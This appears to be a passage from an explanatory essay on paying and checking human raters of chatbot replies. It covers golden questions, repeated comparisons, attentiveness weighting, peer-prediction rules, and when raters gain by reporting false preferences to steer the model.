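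The paper also reports an experiment with 90 people recruited through the platform Prolific. Each participant made nine comparisons, choosing the safer of two replies each time. Two of the comparisons were golden questions, and participants who got both right received a bonus worth half the base fee. For half the participants, the golden questions contained an instruction such as "Please select Response 1", while for the other half they looked like the other comparisons.

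| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven among those who passed | Among those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary in appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful from careless raters somewhat better, but with 45 people in each half the difference could easily be chance. Since everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show whether it made people more careful. The researchers chose comparisons with fairly clear answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions of taste.

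### Asking the same person twice

On questions of taste, an expert who disagrees with a rater may just have different preferences. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how many answers an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on some comparisons. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal checker who knew what share of people preferred each reply would need to check 100 to 500 answers. A rater might produce only 1,000 answers a week.

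They propose repeating some comparisons and checking whether the rater gives the same answer. If she reads a share η of the comparisons and guesses on the rest, she agrees with herself with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2,

where δ measures how inconsistent she is even when she reads. With δ = 0.02, a fully careful rater agrees with herself 99% of the time, while one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons does so 89% of the time. A careful rater and a careful expert would agree only 61% of the time if each had a 73% chance of choosing the more popular reply.

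This difference affects how much the developer has to pay for a perfect score. Suppose careful work costs a rater $40 more in effort each week than random clicking, and her pay rises in proportion to the share of checks she passes. With repeated questions, a perfect score has to be worth at least $82, because careful work raises her pass rate from 50% to 99%. With the expert, it has to be worth at least $378.

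Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare this kind of proportional pay with a single bonus for passing a threshold. They measure how much worse off the developer is than if he could observe effort directly. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 reduces this shortfall to about a quarter of its original size under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under a bonus. They used proofs and calculations on existing datasets, and did not test the contracts on workers.

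The method's advantage depends on δ being small, but a sincere rater with a reward gap of 1 agrees with herself only 61% of the time and has a δ of about 0.79. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotations don't reflect a settled preference. In such cases, a consistency bonus would penalise honest people with weak preferences and reward anyone who always chose the longer reply.

### Weighing the answers of unpaid users

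A chatbot company cannot easily give its ordinary users test questions or ask them to repeat comparisons. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user one reply from a strong model and one from a weaker model. If careful users prefer the strong model's reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

The company can estimate μ by having experts label a few dozen comparisons. If μ is 0.9 and a user chooses the strong model 70% of the time, her estimated attentiveness is 0.5. With 50 answers, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, so it is rough for any one person but can still help the company remove the least careful users.

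Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who each labelled 50 comparisons. A reward model supplied the careful answers, and the careless ones were random. In four tests, training on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, rather than on everyone, raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering users did not help when both replies came from equally good models, because careful and careless users then made the same choices on average.

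These simulated users differed only in how often they answered carefully. A real user might read every reply and still prefer the strong model's only 60% of the time because she likes shorter answers. The formula would estimate her attentiveness at 0.25, and the company would probably discard her answers. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which would help only if people with similar tastes ended up in the same group.

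### Do honest minorities lose money?

The payment schemes differ considerably in how they pay raters in the minority. In the two-style example, raters who prefer the old style expect to be in the minority. The table shows what each rater expects to earn on average.

| Payment rule | Prefers new, honest | Prefers old, honest | Prefers old, reports new |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for agreement | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
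| Peer prediction | $0.84 | $0.76 | $0.72 |
| Peer Truth Serum | $1.07 | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| Agreement compared across questions | $0.05 | $0.15 | −$0.15 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum, both scores | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Simple agreement is the only rule under which minority raters are better off lying. Honest minority raters earn less than honest majority raters under peer prediction, but more under the last three rules.

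But these averages assume that a minority rater doesn't know how small her minority is. If 90% of people turn out to prefer the new style, her answer scores −0.76 under the Bayesian Truth Serum. Someone in a small religious group may know from experience that few others share her views on certain questions. If she knows that 90% of the other raters will say "new", she gets $1.20 for lying and 40 cents for honesty under the Peer Truth Serum payments in the example. If the developer and all the raters know the split exactly, the last three rules give her no reason either to lie or to be honest, since she can no longer infer anything about the others from her own taste.

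Golden questions can also penalise raters with minority opinions if the developer chooses the questions by how confident a reward model is about the answers. A model trained mostly on majority opinion may be confident about a matter of taste, so questions of fact are safer.

### When influence is worth more than the fee

All these schemes assume that a rater does not care what the developer does with her answer. Lehmann states this assumption and notes that people who do care need different incentives. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that raters want to save effort rather than steer the model.

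Suppose a rater does want to change the model. Let V be what the change is worth to her, p the chance that her false answer brings it about, and L the pay she expects to lose by lying. She gains by lying if

p × V > L.

In the peer prediction example, a rater's loss from a false answer, L, is 4 cents. If the chance p that her answer changes the chatbot's behaviour is one in 10,000, she lies whenever that change is worth more than $400 to her. A rater whose company would gain $100,000 if the chatbot favoured its product would need to lose at least $10 per false answer to have no incentive to lie. The developer doesn't know which raters have such a stake, so he would have to make the payments 250 times as large for everyone.

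Higher pay can help when raters have only a small stake in the outcome. Lehmann reports that Baillon and colleagues add outside reasons to lie to their model of the betting scheme and find that larger rewards still make people more truthful. VCG charges instead rise with the harm a person's influence does to others.

For golden questions and consistency checks, L can be zero. A rater who wants to favour her political party can answer the obvious test questions correctly and give the same false answer each time a political question comes up. She keeps her whole bonus, so any chance of influence makes lying worthwhile. An unpaid user has no fee to lose, and she can keep her estimated attentiveness high by choosing the better reply on every other topic.

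A developer can reduce p by giving each contested question to more raters, but this doesn't protect him from an organised group. Suppose more than an eighth of the raters in the peer prediction example always report "old". Even someone who prefers the new style then expects less than 70% of the others to report "new", so she earns more by falsely reporting "old", which makes L negative.
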